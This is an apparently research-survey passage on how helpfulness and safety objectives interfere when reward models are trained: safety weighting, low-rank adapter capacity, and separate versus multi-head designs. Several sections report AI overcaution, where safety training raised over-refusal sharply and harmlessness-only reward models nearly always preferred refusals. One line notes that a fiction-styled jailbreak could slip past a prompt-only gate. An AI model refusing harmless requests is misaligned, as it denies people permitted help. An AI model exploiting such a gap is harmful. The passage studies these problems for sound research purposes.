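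The covariance law applies to a policy trained on a flawed reward model's scores. If a mixed reward model usually ranks harmful answers above refusals, its scores have a negative covariance with true safety, and training the policy on them lowers safety. But the law doesn't describe how the reward model itself learns, because it trains on fixed preference pairs and doesn't generate the answers. For the same reason, COVER can't be applied to it directly. The closest equivalent would be to track the inner product of the safety gradient with the combined gradient and raise the safety weight when that product gets too low. It is still an open question whether interference in reward models depends as strongly on the backbone, but the differences between the GPT-2 and SmolLM2 models suggest that it might.

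### Where weighting fails

The safety weight w multiplies correct and incorrect safety labels alike. If 20% of the safety labels for some kind of request are wrong at random, the Bradley-Terry loss on those pairs is lowest when the model gives the correct answer an 80% chance of winning, whatever the value of w. The weight matters more when safety and helpfulness labels contradict each other on the same pair. Suppose one safety label prefers a refusal and one helpfulness label, with a weight of 1, prefers a harmful plan. The combined loss is lowest when the refusal's score exceeds the plan's by log w. This gap is 1.1 when w = 3, and the plan scores higher whenever w is below 1.

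More safety data can even make safety worse. *DataRx* (2026) mixed safety examples into the data for fine-tuning policies on maths problems. When the examples came from BeaverTails, increasing their share of the data reduced safety. *DataRx* attributes this to noisy or low-quality examples, which may have interfered with what the policies had already learned.

Developers can also choose the wrong weight if their validation set contains little safety data. Suppose that raising w from 1 to 3 lowers helpfulness accuracy from 72% to 71% and raises safety accuracy from 60% to 75%. On a validation set with 5% safety pairs, average accuracy falls from 71.4% to 71.2%, so the developer keeps w = 1. Also, an accuracy of 70% measured on only 100 safety pairs has a standard error of almost five points, so the developer cannot reliably distinguish between similar weights.

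Reporting each objective separately shows losses that an average can hide. *Data-Efficient LLM Safety Alignment Guided by Interpretable Features* (2026) does this for a policy rather than a reward model. It tests 15 mixtures of safety examples and examples that discourage over-refusal, and measures unsafe answers and over-refusals on the same validation set. The chosen mixture has 1,200 examples of each kind.

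Measuring over-refusal is necessary because a higher safety weight can simply teach a model to refuse more. *Safety for Whom?* (2026) reports an extreme case. After an 8-billion-parameter policy was trained to refuse harmful political requests, its rate of unsafe answers across several kinds of harm fell from 26% to 0.1%, but its over-refusal on XSTest rose from 2% to 74%. *ContraSafe-VL* (2026) also found that safety training can increase over-refusal in policies that handle images. Tanwar and Atanasova's harmlessness-only reward models, which represent the limiting case of a very large safety weight, nearly always preferred refusals. When Bai and colleagues varied the safety weight, they measured general helpfulness accuracy, which doesn't show the effect on harmless requests that sound alarming.

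Restoring general data can undo much of the over-refusal caused by adding refusal examples. *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2* (2026) describes a small Brazilian-Portuguese policy whose developers added more refusal examples without adding general data. The general share fell from about 49% to 10.6%, and over-refusal nearly doubled. Restoring the share fixed most of the problem, but the policy still refused some requests for advice on helping a friend in crisis, so the developers had to add more examples of good answers to such requests. These intermediate tests used only 34 over-refusal prompts, so the size of each improvement is uncertain.

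A single safety weight is too coarse if most of the safety data consists of refusals. *Command A* (2025), Cohere's report on a policy model, calls it crucial to split safety data into requests the model should refuse and requests it should answer, so that developers can balance the two separately.

*Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) builds the same distinction into the labels for a reward model. For harmful prompts, the preferred answer is safe and the rejected one is unsafe. For safe prompts, the preferred answer is helpful and the rejected one is an unnecessary refusal. A reward model that always preferred refusals would get every safe-prompt pair wrong, so raising the weight on this safety data would no longer reward it for always preferring refusals.

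## Experiments on the capacity of low-rank adapters

Reweighting and resampling change how strongly each objective acts on the shared parameters, but not how many parameters are shared. Developers often keep that number small by training a low-rank adapter instead of the whole network. If a lack of capacity causes negative transfer, it should be easiest to see in adapters. Most of the relevant experiments used text classifiers or language models, and the main one on a reward model didn't include safety.

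### What rank limits

With an adapter on a frozen weight matrix W₀, the layer's output for an input x becomes

$$h = W_0x + \frac{\alpha}{r}BAx,$$

where B has d rows and r columns, A has r rows and k columns, and α is a constant that the developer chooses. The number r is the rank. Training usually starts with random numbers in A and zeros in B, so at first the adapter has no effect.

A rank-r adapter for a d by k matrix has r(d + k) trainable parameters. For a 4096 by 4096 matrix at rank 16, that is 16 × 8,192 = 131,072, or 0.78% of the 16.8 million parameters in the full matrix. At rank 256, it is about 2.1 million, or 12.5%.

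Rank also limits what the adapter can do with those parameters. The product Ax is a list of only r numbers, so the adapter can respond to at most r independent directions in the input and change the output along at most r directions.

### How a stronger objective crowds out a weaker one

Two objectives can compete for an adapter even when they don't conflict. Suppose that the input direction v_H matters only for helpfulness and v_S only for safety. Helpfulness requires the adapter's update ΔW to turn v_H into 3u_H, and safety requires it to turn v_S into u_S. All four vectors have length one, and each pair is perpendicular. With squared error, the losses are

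$$L_H=\|\Delta W v_H-3u_H\|^2,\qquad L_S=\|\Delta W v_S-u_S\|^2.$$

If training could change the full matrix freely, the two gradients would be perpendicular at every point. A rank-two adapter can bring both losses to zero.

A rank-one adapter can respond to only one input direction. If that direction lies at an angle θ from v_H towards v_S, the lowest total loss it can reach is

$$L_H+L_S = 1+8\sin^2\theta.$$

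The minimum is at θ = 0, where helpfulness loss is 0 and safety loss is 1. Safety loss was also 1 before training, so the best rank-one adapter learns nothing about safety. The total loss still falls from 10 to 1, so a developer who looked only at the total would see a 90% improvement.

Reweighting doesn't solve this problem. With a weight w on safety, the helpfulness component has strength 3 and the safety component has strength √w. The best adapter keeps only the stronger one, which is helpfulness when w is below 9 and safety when w is above 9. Fitting both requires a second rank.

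The bottleneck can also create gradient conflict where the full matrix has none. Suppose α/r = 1, v_H and v_S are the input axes, u_H and u_S are the output axes, and both entries of B and both entries of A equal 1. The helpfulness gradient with respect to these four entries is (−4, 2, −2, 0), and the safety gradient is (2, 0, 0, 2). Their cosine is −0.58, while the cosine over the full matrix is zero.

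The effect may be less clear-cut in a real reward model, which has adapters on many matrices and a loss that is not a squared error on one of them. Safety is not always the weaker signal, but it plausibly is in HH-RLHF, where only about a quarter of the pairs concern safety.

### Projection inside a shared adapter

Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Task Conflicts in Multi-Task LoRA via Orthogonal Gradient Projection*, argue that low rank makes gradients from different tasks conflict more often. Their method, Ortho-LoRA, applies PCGrad's projection separately to the gradients of LoRA's two matrices, A and B. Conflict in A means that the tasks require different features from the input, and conflict in B means that they require different uses of those features. Projecting separately lets tasks keep sharing one matrix when they conflict only in the other.

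They tested it on RoBERTa-base, a text model with 125 million parameters, using three classification tasks. The figures are F1 scores for paraphrase detection and accuracy for the other two tasks, all as percentages. All adapters have rank 8.

| Training | Inference | Paraphrase | Sentiment | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One adapter per task | 87.4 | 88.1 | 94.2 | 89.9 |
| One shared adapter | 85.9 | 86.5 | 92.8 | 88.4 |
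| One shared adapter, Ortho-LoRA | 87.1 | 87.9 | 93.9 | 89.6 |

Sharing lowered the average by 1.5 points, and projection recovered 1.2 of them, or 80%. The paper's abstract gives 95%, which doesn't match these results. The projected adapter has rank 8, the same as the ordinary shared one, so rank 8 is enough for a nearly lossless solution. Most of the drop therefore came from how training searched for a solution, not from the adapter's limited capacity.

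Yang and colleagues also varied the rank of the shared adapter:

| Rank | Shared adapter | With Ortho-LoRA |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 87.8 | 89.1 |
| 8 | 88.4 | 89.6 |
| 16 | 88.9 | 89.8 |
| 32 | 89.2 | 89.9 |

Increasing the rank helped, and projection helped most at the lowest rank. But the shared adapter at rank 32 scored 0.7 points lower than the three separate rank-8 adapters, even though it has more parameters than all three combined. Projection at rank 4 did about as well as ordinary training at rank 32, with an eighth of the parameters.

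These differences are small, and Yang and colleagues don't report how much results varied between runs. They also don't report gradient cosines, so it is unclear whether conflict was more common at low rank. Training with projection took 1.4 times as long.

### One large adapter or several small ones

Khan's capacity bound, which limits how much information shared features can carry about several tasks, extends to adapters. Khan treats Ax as a noisy signal with noise variance σ². If κ limits the size of A, and λ is the largest variance of the layer's input in any direction, then the capacity C satisfies

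$$C \le \frac{r}{2}\log\!\left(1+\frac{\kappa\lambda}{r\sigma^2}\right).$$

Capacity therefore grows at most in proportion to rank. A shared adapter needs a rank roughly proportional to the number of independent tasks to keep the same amount of information about each.

Khan's own experiments show something that doesn't follow from the bound alone. They use BERT, another small text model, and compare adapter arrangements with the same total rank. Each task is one of the 12 most frequent labels in a dataset of texts labelled with emotions. The clustered arrangement groups labels with similar gradients and gives each group its own adapter. The score is the probability that the model ranks a random example with the label above a random example without it, so guessing would score 0.5.

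| Total rank | One shared adapter | One adapter per cluster |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.708 | 0.821 |
| 16 | 0.734 | 0.804 |
| 24 | 0.596 | 0.809 |
| 32 | 0.682 | 0.813 |

On eight language-understanding tasks, the shared adapter scored 0.712 at rank 2 and 0.715 at rank 64. Eight private adapters, each of rank 1, scored 0.720. Since a 32-fold increase in rank raised the shared adapter's score by only 0.003, the results suggest that a shortage of rank was not holding it back.

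Two separate rank-4 adapters outperform a shared rank-8 adapter, even though the shared adapter could represent the sum of their updates, which has a rank of at most 8. With a shared adapter, every input passes through both updates, whereas with separate adapters each input passes only through the update for its task. Training a shared adapter therefore requires learning to keep the two updates from interfering with each other.

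Some of the shared adapters' poor performance may also come from how their output was scaled. Khan kept α at 16. With the usual α/r scaling, this multiplies the output of a private rank-1 adapter by 16 and that of a shared rank-32 adapter by 0.5. Unless the learning rates compensated, the shared adapters had a weaker effect as rank rose.

### Competition between perpendicular gradients

In *Routing Is Not Enough*, Chowdhury, Mahjabin and colleagues (2026) report a case that looks like the crowding-out example, where the objectives are perpendicular. They attached adapters to the experts in mixture-of-experts models, in which a router sends each token to a few of many small expert networks. They then fine-tuned these models on Python code, either alone or mixed with text from another field.

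In one model, code and biomedical text used almost entirely different experts, with an average overlap of 0.056 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the cosine between their adapter gradients averaged −0.002. Adding biomedical text still made the model much worse at predicting code. In a second model, OLMoE-1B-7B, perplexity on code rose from 50 with code alone to 61 when a fifth of the examples were biomedical and 110 when half were. Chowdhury and colleagues conclude that the gradients, though nearly perpendicular, were competing for the few directions inside each adapter.

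Part of the harm has a simpler cause. The total number of examples was fixed at 2,000, so a half-and-half mixture contained half as much code. A control run in the experiment that mixed code with maths problems measures this effect:

| Training | Code perplexity |
|---|---|
| All code | 28.5 |
| Half as much code, nothing added | 35.4 |
| Half code, half maths | 40.5 |

About 7 of the 12 points came from having less code and about 5 from adding maths. The control is evidence of some interference, but less than the headline comparison suggests.

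The cosine of −0.002 is also hard to interpret. It could mean that the fields are independent, or that noise hid a conflict. Noisy gradients have cosines near zero whatever the true angle is, and Chowdhury and colleagues don't report the cosine between two batches of code for comparison.

Their remedy, SpawnLoRA, starts with a normal adapter on each expert. When an adapter stops changing while the two fields' losses remain far apart, SpawnLoRA adds a small extra adapter to that expert, with a learned gate that controls how strongly it acts on each input. When maths problems made up half the training data, code perplexity rose by 7.8 over code-only training, compared with 12.5 for ordinary adapters. The extra adapters increased the number of trainable parameters by 8%. Raising every adapter from rank 16 to 17 added nearly the same number of parameters but reduced the harm by only 2% in a single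 run. The placement of the extra capacity, or the gate that controlled it, evidently mattered more than the amount.

Chowdhury and colleagues also make the stronger claim that increasing a shared adapter's rank can worsen contention, based on DR-LoRA, a method that raises ranks during training. But DR-LoRA did more damage than fixed-rank adapters in only three of their six comparisons, and less in the other three. It also adapted more matrices and used a different dropout setting, so the comparisons don't isolate the effect of rank.

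### Why overlap can grow with rank

Das and Roy (2026), in *Safe Context Switching for Agents in the Wild*, report a "Capacity Paradox", in which adapters with higher rank overlap more. They trained separate adapters one after another, for example on maths, then on following instructions, then on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions that they use as a safety task. They measured the overlap between two adapters as the square root of the sum of the squared entries of B₁ᵀB₂.

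Taken at face value, this seems to contradict the idea that more rank gives objectives more room. But the measure rises with rank even for adapters that have nothing to do with each other. Suppose the columns of each B are perpendicular and have length one, as the definition assumes. If two adapters pick r random directions each out of d, an average fraction r/d of each direction's squared length falls inside the other adapter's space. Adding this up over r directions gives r²/d, so the overlap is typically about r/√d. With d = 4,096:

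| Rank | Overlap by chance | Directions shared, on average | Directions left over |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.125 | 0.02 | 7.98 |
| 64 | 1 | 1 | 63 |
| 128 | 2 | 4 | 124 |

Das and Roy report an overlap of about 1.29 between their rank-64 reasoning and safety adapters. At a width of 4,096, chance would give an overlap of 1.0, and the maximum possible is 8. Most of the overlap may therefore be due to the size of the adapters.

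The table also shows how the finding fits with the capacity argument. A higher rank gives two adapters more directions in common and many more that they don't share. Capacity determines whether a good solution for both tasks exists, while overlap depends on which directions training uses for each task. When Das and Roy added a penalty on overlap, overlap fell below 0.03, and accuracy on TruthfulQA with maths still in the context rose from 35.1% to 58.1%, close to the 58.4% that the model scored with a clean context. The adapters therefore had enough capacity to separate the tasks, but ordinary training didn't use it. Each task had its own adapter, so these results don't measure competition within a shared one.

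Separating adapters too strongly can also reduce accuracy. Tian, Ledent and Sun (2026), in *Scalable Multi-Task Low-Rank Model Adaptation*, studied adapters that share one matrix A but each have their own B, with a router that mixes their outputs. A moderate penalty on overlap raised accuracy on a set of reasoning tasks by 1.7 points, to 38.0%, but a penalty four times as strong lowered it again by 1.8 points. Tian and colleagues think that the strongest directions in each adapter hold knowledge that the tasks share, so their method, mtLoRA, penalises overlap mainly in the weaker ones. Their evidence that the strongest directions hold shared knowledge is partly circular, because their alignment score multiplies the agreement between directions by the strength of those directions.

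Something similar could apply to reward models. A model needs to understand a request before it can judge how helpful or safe an answer is, and a design that kept the two objectives separate throughout the model might have to learn to understand requests twice.

The biggest gain in mtLoRA came from moving the adapters. These are the average accuracies over four benchmarks, all with rank 16:

| Position of adapters | Parameters | Accuracy |
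|---|---|---|
| On two matrices inside attention | 75.5 million | 61.1% |
| Alongside feed-forward blocks | 37.7 million | 63.0% |
| Alongside attention and feed-forward blocks | 75.5 million | 63.1% |

Half as many parameters in a better position raised accuracy by 1.9 points, and doubling the number again added only 0.1. Tian and colleagues attribute the gain to weaker gradient conflict, because the average cosine between tasks moved from −0.054 to −0.013. In a second measurement on different data, however, the cosines were 0.58 for the old position and 0.54 for the new one, and there the paper counts the *lower* number as less conflict. The accuracy gain is clear enough, but the explanation isn't. (The paper's most dramatic figure, a fall from 88.2% to 2.0% as the number of image tasks grew from 5 to 15, comes from averaging separately trained adapters and is no guide to joint training.)

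### How much rank preference learning needs

The rank needed to represent a solution may be lower than the rank needed to find it. Zhang, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *A Fine-Grained Analysis of the LoRA Fine-Tuning Landscape*, study when training a single adapter can get stuck at a poor solution. Let r⋆ be the rank of the best solution, and let c_min and c_max be the smallest and largest curvature of the loss along low-rank directions. Their condition for having no bad local minima simplifies to

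$$\frac{r}{r_\star} > \left(\frac{c_{\max}}{c_{\min}}-1\right)^2.$$

If the largest curvature is three times the smallest, the guarantee requires the adapter's rank to be more than four times that of the solution. For a solution of rank 2, as in the crowding-out example, the adapter must have rank at least 9. This condition is sufficient but not necessary, so training may well succeed at lower ranks. Still, the condition gives one reason why raising the rank could reduce negative transfer even when the smaller adapter could already represent both objectives.

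A higher rank doesn't always help. Zhang and colleagues cite an earlier experiment with 15,000 training examples in which raising the rank from 16 to 32 lowered average accuracy on eight commonsense tasks from 81.8% to 80.3%.

A preference label that picks one of two answers carries at most one bit, so the labels for HH-RLHF's roughly 161,000 pairs carry at most about 161,000 bits. Rank-16 adapters on just two 4096 by 4096 matrices in each of 32 layers have about 8.4 million parameters, or more than 50 per label. Such adapters are therefore unlikely to lack the capacity to store the information in the labels. If their capacity is limited at all, the limit is more likely to be the number of directions available in particular layers.

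Preferences on a narrow topic may need very few directions. In *Embeddings for Preferences, Not Semantics*, Blair, Procaccia and Tambe (2026) predicted which statements people would endorse in online debates about subjects such as abortion and the minimum wage. They used a frozen text model to turn each statement into a list of numbers. When votes on the topic were available, learning a low-rank projection of those numbers worked better than fine-tuning the model on preferences in general. But the projection was trained on votes from the same topic it was tested on, while a reward model has to cover thousands of topics at once.

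Some developers avoid the question by choosing a high rank. In *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning*, Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues (2026) trained reward models to choose between truthful and deceptive answers, using Llama backbones with 1 billion to 405 billion parameters. They used rank 256 throughout. In describing an earlier fine-tuning stage, they explain that they wanted the adapters to behave like full fine-tuning. This is a sensible precaution in a study that isn't about rank, but it isn't evidence that a reward model needs rank 256.

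Two results from earlier sections limit how much low rank can explain. Tanwar and Atanasova updated every parameter of their reward models instead of using adapters, and mixed training still lowered accuracy on dangerous requests by 54 points, so negative transfer on safety doesn't require a low-rank bottleneck. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model with an adapter on ordinary HH-RLHF, and it learned to match the standard to the prompt. An adapter can therefore have enough capacity for both objectives, at least on prompts that resemble the training data.

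### A reward model with one adapter per quality

Developers can train several adapters so that objectives don't have to compete for one. *DMoERM* (Quan, 2024) did this for a reward model based on Qwen-1.8B-Chat, using about 21,700 mostly Chinese examples.

Quan first tested whether different kinds of conversation interfere with each other in an ordinary reward model. The table gives accuracy on preference pairs of each kind:

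| Test data | Trained on that kind only | Trained on all three |
|---|---|---|
| Role play | 56.7% | 52.0% |
| Small talk | 54.3% | 51.5% |
| Creative writing | 58.1% | 54.8% |

Mixing lowered accuracy in every case. Role play lost 4.7 points, most of the 6.7 by which the specialised model had beaten the 50% expected from guessing. This is negative transfer in a reward model between kinds of data with no obvious moral tension.

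DMoERM separates the data at two levels. A router first sends each conversation to a reward model for its category, such as role play. Within each category, training has three stages:

1. Quan fine-tunes the whole category model on 60% of the human preference pairs.
2. With that model frozen, Quan trains one adapter for each of several qualities. For role play there are six, including empathy and richness of content. A commercial language model, Ernie Bot, supplies the labels by judging which answer is better on each quality.
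3. A small network learns to merge the adapters' internal features into one score, using the remaining 40% of the human pairs.

For role play, test accuracy was 56% after the first stage and 68% after the third. The backbone stays frozen in the second stage and each quality has its own adapter, so learning one quality can't damage another.

It is unclear how much of the 12-point gain came from keeping the adapters apart. The final model also learned from Ernie Bot's labels and from the other 40% of the human data, neither of which the first-stage model had seen. Judging one quality at a time may also be easier than judging overall preference. The adapters agreed with Ernie Bot's labels on 80 to 86% of test pairs, and in a separate trial human annotators agreed with each other more often about single qualities than about overall preference. Quan could have isolated the effect of separation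 by training a single adapter with six heads on all six sets of labels and merging the results in the same way.

The same design would be easy to apply to helpfulness and safety, with one adapter for each, but it has two drawbacks. Each adapter changes the backbone's calculations, so scoring an answer takes one pass through the network per adapter. The merging network also still has to set how much to lower the score of a useful but dangerous answer, so a badly trained one could discard a correct judgment from the safety adapter.

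### Varying rank in a safety reward model

None of these studies varies the rank of an adapter while measuring helpfulness and safety accuracy in the same reward model. A fairly simple experiment would be to train helpfulness-only, safety-only and mixed reward models on one backbone with seven or eight billion parameters, using ranks 1, 4, 16, 64 and 256 as well as full fine-tuning. With three random seeds each, this would take 54 runs, the same number that Tanwar and Atanasova trained. The safety data should include harmless requests that sound dangerous, so that a model can't score well by always preferring refusals. The learning rate should be tuned separately at every rank, because otherwise the effect of a badly scaled update could be mistaken for a lack of capacity.

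The experiments should plot the safety accuracy of the mixed model minus that of the safety-only model at the same rank. Comparing each mixed model with a full-rank safety-only model would confuse negative transfer with the accuracy normally lost by using a small adapter. If capacity is the cause, the gap should be large at rank 1 and shrink towards the full fine-tuning result as rank grows. A gap of the same size at every rank would suggest that the cause is the labels, the data mixture or the optimisation instead.

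Crowding out predicts that, at low rank, raising the safety weight should do little at first and then abruptly make safety accuracy jump and helpfulness accuracy collapse. At a higher rank, the change should be gradual.

A researcher could get a first indication, without training any adapters, of whether safety is the weaker signal that a small adapter would drop. They would subtract the original weights from those of a fully fine-tuned mixed reward model and split each matrix of changes into components ordered by strength. They would then keep only the strongest 256 components of each matrix, then 64, 16, 4 and 1, and measure safety and helpfulness accuracy each time. If safety depends on the weaker components, its accuracy should fall first. The test takes only a few hours of computation, but it would probably overstate the rank that training needs, because full fine-tuning does not constrain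 its changes to be low-rank.

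## Comparisons of separate, multi-head and single-score designs

DMoERM gives each quality its own adapter. Developers can share fewer parameters than this by training a whole reward model for each objective, or share more by putting several heads on one backbone. Most published comparisons of these designs also change the labels, the data or the rule for combining scores, so they rarely show that sharing fewer parameters caused a better result.

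### Llama 2's two reward models

Meta trained separate reward models for helpfulness and safety for Llama 2, its 2023 family of chat models, because it expected a single model to struggle with both. Annotators judged the two objectives in separate tasks with separate guidelines, and Meta collected about 1.4 million comparisons. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Test set | Safety model | Helpfulness model |
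|---|---|---|
| Meta, safety | 64.5 | 62.8 |
| Meta, helpfulness | 56.2 | 63.2 |
| Anthropic, harmlessness | 74.7 | 71.0 |
| Anthropic, helpfulness | 55.4 | 72.0 |

Meta's helpfulness and safety reward models each did better on their own objective, but both were trained on a mix of helpfulness and safety data. The helpfulness model was trained on all of Meta's helpfulness comparisons plus an equal amount of data from its safety comparisons and public datasets. About 10% of the safety model's data concerned helpfulness. Meta didn't report a single model intended to score both objectives, so the 1.7-point gap on its safety test doesn't measure negative transfer.

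The helpfulness model is close to a mixed model, and it scored only 1.7 to 3.7 points below the safety model on safety. That fits the finding by Bai and colleagues that large reward models handle mixed data well. The gap was wider on the safety pairs that matter most, those where annotators rated one response "significantly better". The helpfulness model got 10.1% of these wrong, and the safety model 5.7%.

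Meta also found that the 10% of helpfulness data made the safety model more accurate, especially on pairs in which both answers were safe, which made up 47% of the safety dataset. Detecting unsafe content doesn't help to rank two safe answers, so the model presumably had to rank them by general quality, which it can learn from helpfulness data. Keeping the two datasets strictly separate would lose this positive transfer.

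The policy needed a single reward, so Meta chose between the two scores with a rule:

$$r=\begin{cases} r_S & \text{if the prompt is tagged as risky or } r_S<0.15\\ r_H & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

On Meta's safety test, 89% of the answers with a safety score below 0.15 were unsafe, but the threshold caught only 55% of all unsafe answers. If a risky prompt had no tag, the unsafe answers that the threshold missed would have received their helpfulness score, and harmful instructions can score well on helpfulness. For tagged prompts, the rule used only the safety score.

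Developers still choose the reward by prompt type when training policies, as in *Reasoning as an Adaptive Defense for Safety*. *Towards Mitigating Deceptive Safety Alignment in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) uses one reward model for harmful prompts and another, which penalises refusals, for benign prompts.

### Safe RLHF and its adaptive weight

In *Safe RLHF*, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) also trained two separate models, but let the balance between them change while the policy learned. Their annotators ranked each pair of answers once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. They also marked each answer as safe or unsafe after checking it against 14 categories of harm.

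The helpfulness rankings train an ordinary reward model. The harmlessness rankings and the safety marks train a cost model C, which gives higher scores to more harmful answers. Let y_a be the more harmful answer in a pair and y_b the less harmful one, and let s be +1 for an unsafe answer and −1 for a safe one. The loss is

$$L_C=-\log\sigma\big(C(y_a)-C(y_b)\big)-\log\sigma\big(s_a C(y_a)\big)-\log\sigma\big(s_b C(y_b)\big).$$

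The first term is the Bradley-Terry loss. The other two terms push the costs of unsafe answers above zero and those of safe answers below it, which adds a zero point that an ordinary reward model lacks. A cost of −2 therefore means "safe" for any prompt.

The ranking and classification terms can work against each other. Suppose both answers are safe and both costs start at zero. The ranking term pushes the cost of y_a up and the classification term pushes it down, each with a gradient of 0.5, so the cost doesn't move at first. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) criticises the design for this conflict and gives a counterexample in which misclassification persists with as few as five answers. Its own cost model learns from labelled answers and needs no pairs.

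When Dai and colleagues train the policy, they maximise the average reward J_R while requiring that the average cost J_C, plus a margin that the developer sets, stay at or below zero. They turn this into

$$\min_\theta \max_{\lambda\ge 0}\;\big[-J_R(\theta)+\lambda J_C(\theta)\big].$$

Training alternates between updating the policy's parameters θ and the weight λ. If the policy is too harmful on average, λ rises and safety counts for more. Once the policy meets the constraint, λ falls and helpfulness counts for more. The constraint applies only to the average cost. If 90% of answers have a cost of −1 and 10% have a cost of 5, the average is −0.4, so the policy meets a constraint with no margin even though one answer in ten is harmful.

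After three rounds of data collection and training, the share of harmful answers on the researchers' test prompts fell from 53.1% for the original 7-billion-parameter Alpaca policy to 2.5%. Human judges also found the final policy much more helpful.

To test Safe RLHF's adaptive weight, λ, Dai and colleagues trained policies on the reward minus ν times the cost, with ν fixed at 0.01, 0.5, 1, 2, 5, 10 or 100. The low and high values improved one objective at the expense of the other. Weights of 1 and 2 gave a better balance, but GPT-4 still preferred Safe RLHF's results. Every policy used the same kinds of reward and cost model, so the comparison tests how to combine two scores. As with RACO, if λ settles, a fixed weight could have led to the same stopping point, so the advantage must come from the path training took or from a value of λ that the seven fixed weights missed.

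A second experiment comes closer to comparing one score with two. Annotators gave a single overall preference for each pair, and the researchers used these preferences to train a policy in the conventional way. Helpfulness improved notably, but harmlessness improved much less than with Safe RLHF. Annotators also agreed less often on the single preference (61.7%) than on helpfulness alone (69.0%) or safety alone (66.5%). The weaker safety could therefore come from the noisier labels or from the single score.

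### Heads on a frozen backbone

Wang, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts*, describe ArmoRM, a reward model with 19 heads for qualities such as helpfulness, correctness, verbosity and safety. The paper's formula trains the backbone and the heads together, but in the implementation the researchers kept the backbone frozen. They took it from an existing 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 reward model, saved its features and fitted the heads by linear regression on a CPU.

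This means that ArmoRM's heads can't damage one another. With fixed features f, the total squared error is

$$\sum_{k=1}^{19}\|w_k^\top f-r_k\|^2,$$

and each w_k appears in only one term. Adding or removing the safety head leaves the best helpfulness head exactly as it was. But freezing doesn't repair earlier interference. The backbone had already learned from pooled preferences with a single score, and if that training erased a feature that safety judgments need, no linear head can restore it.

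A small network called a gate then takes the backbone's features for the prompt and assigns the heads non-negative weights that add up to 1. Wang and colleagues want safety to count heavily for risky prompts and very little for maths problems. Many heads also reward length, so before applying the weights, the researchers subtract enough of the verbosity score from each head's score to remove its correlation with verbosity. They train the gate on preference pairs with the Bradley-Terry loss, again keeping the backbone frozen.

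On RewardBench, ArmoRM scored 92.2% on safety, compared with 87.8% for the single-score model that supplied its backbone. It scored 11 points higher on reasoning and 12 higher on difficult conversations, but 2.5 lower on easy ones. The old features evidently contained useful safety information that the old head didn't capture well. This would help developers, since fitting new heads takes far less computation than training a new backbone. However, ArmoRM was also trained on extra ratings and preference pairs, so the heads and the gate may not account for all of the improvement.

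Objectives can still compete through the gate. It sets the heads' weights from the prompt alone, without the answer, so a jailbreak that looks like a request for fiction might get the weights for fiction, and a correctly low score from the safety head would then have little effect. A head also may not measure what its name suggests, which is a reason to audit each head separately.

### Ten heads for safety alone

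*Multi-head Reward Aggregation Guided by Entropy* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) proposes ENCORE, a method with ten heads, all for safety rules such as respecting privacy and avoiding discrimination. The 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 rated the answers in about 70,000 preference pairs on each rule, and an 8-billion-parameter reward model learned to predict the ratings.

The researchers noticed that a rule whose ratings were spread widely tended to agree less with human preferences. They measure the spread by entropy H, which is highest when all ratings are equally common, and found correlations with accuracy of about −0.84 to −0.96. ENCORE therefore gives rule k a weight proportional to

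$$e^{-H_k/2}.$$

A rule with one more unit of entropy than another gets 61% as much weight. The table compares the resulting reward model with others on RewardBench's safety tasks, in percent. The overall score also includes the offensive requests, on which every model scored at least 99%.

| Reward model | Dangerous requests | Do Not Answer | XSTest, should refuse | XSTest, should respond | Overall |
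|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single score, from Llama 3.1 | 92.0 | 84.5 | 99.3 | 13.6 | 66.6 |
| Single score, from an existing reward model | 98.0 | 80.8 | 100.0 | 60.0 | 82.7 |
| Ten heads, equal weights | 98.0 | 79.4 | 98.0 | 70.4 | 85.5 |
| Ten heads, learned gate | 97.0 | 77.2 | 98.0 | 73.6 | 86.0 |
| Ten heads, ENCORE | 98.0 | 91.9 | 98.1 | 72.4 | 88.5 |

The first row is an unfair baseline because the multi-head models started from the same reward model as the second row. Compared with the second row, ten equally weighted heads gained 2.8 points, and the entropy weights added another 3.0. The heads helped most on harmless requests that sound alarming. Almost all of the gain from the entropy weights came from Do Not Answer, where the score rose by 12.5 points, or 17 of 136 requests.

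The single-score models were trained only on which answer was preferred, while the heads were trained on ten ratings per answer from a much larger model. A single-score model trained on the average of those ratings would show how much the heads contribute. ENCORE also has no helpfulness head, so its results concern conflicts among safety rules and provide little evidence about whether helpfulness damages safety.

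The theoretical argument for entropy weights is weaker than the evidence from correlations. Li and colleagues prove that a rule gets almost no weight if it doesn't rate better answers higher, and they treat high entropy as a sign of such a rule. Yet a rule could give every preferred answer a random score between 0.5 and 1 and every rejected answer a random score between 0 and 0.5. Its ratings would have the highest possible entropy, but it would always score the preferred answer higher. If a developer added a helpfulness head, the head's ratings would probably vary widely too, and ENCORE would reduce its weight however accurate it was.

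### Training heads one after another or together

Wen and colleagues compared their sequential and parallel designs with a single head, all on the same 7-billion-parameter backbone. In the sequential design, a small network, the voter, merges the scores of the two finished heads. In the parallel design, a third head for the combined score trains alongside the other two. The correct combination depends on the request, since GPT-4o had assigned each one a weighting between pure helpfulness and pure harmlessness. These are the percentages of pairs that each reward model ranked correctly, for pairs whose labelled scores differed by at least two:

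| Design | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single head | – | – | 79.1 |
| Sequential | 92.6 | 87.9 | 85.5 |
| Parallel | 94.6 | 92.6 | 96.3 |

Training everything together improved harmlessness by 4.7 points over the sequential design, though the two designs tied at 98.2% on pairs that differed by at least four. The combined objective therefore didn't damage the safety head relative to sequential training. But both designs trained helpfulness and harmlessness on a shared backbone, so negative transfer could have affected them equally, and there was no harmlessness-only model to compare them with.

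Wen and colleagues attribute the parallel design's lead to "synergistic learning", but its lead on the combined score has a simpler explanation. The voter in the sequential design receives only the helpfulness and harmlessness scores, not the request. Suppose one answer scores 2 for helpfulness and −2 for harmlessness, and another scores −1 and 2. The first should win on a request where only helpfulness counts, and the second on one where only harmlessness counts, but the voter receives the same numbers in both cases and has to rank the answers the same way. The parallel design's third head takes the backbone's features as input, and these contain the request. Giving the voter those features would make the comparison much fairer.

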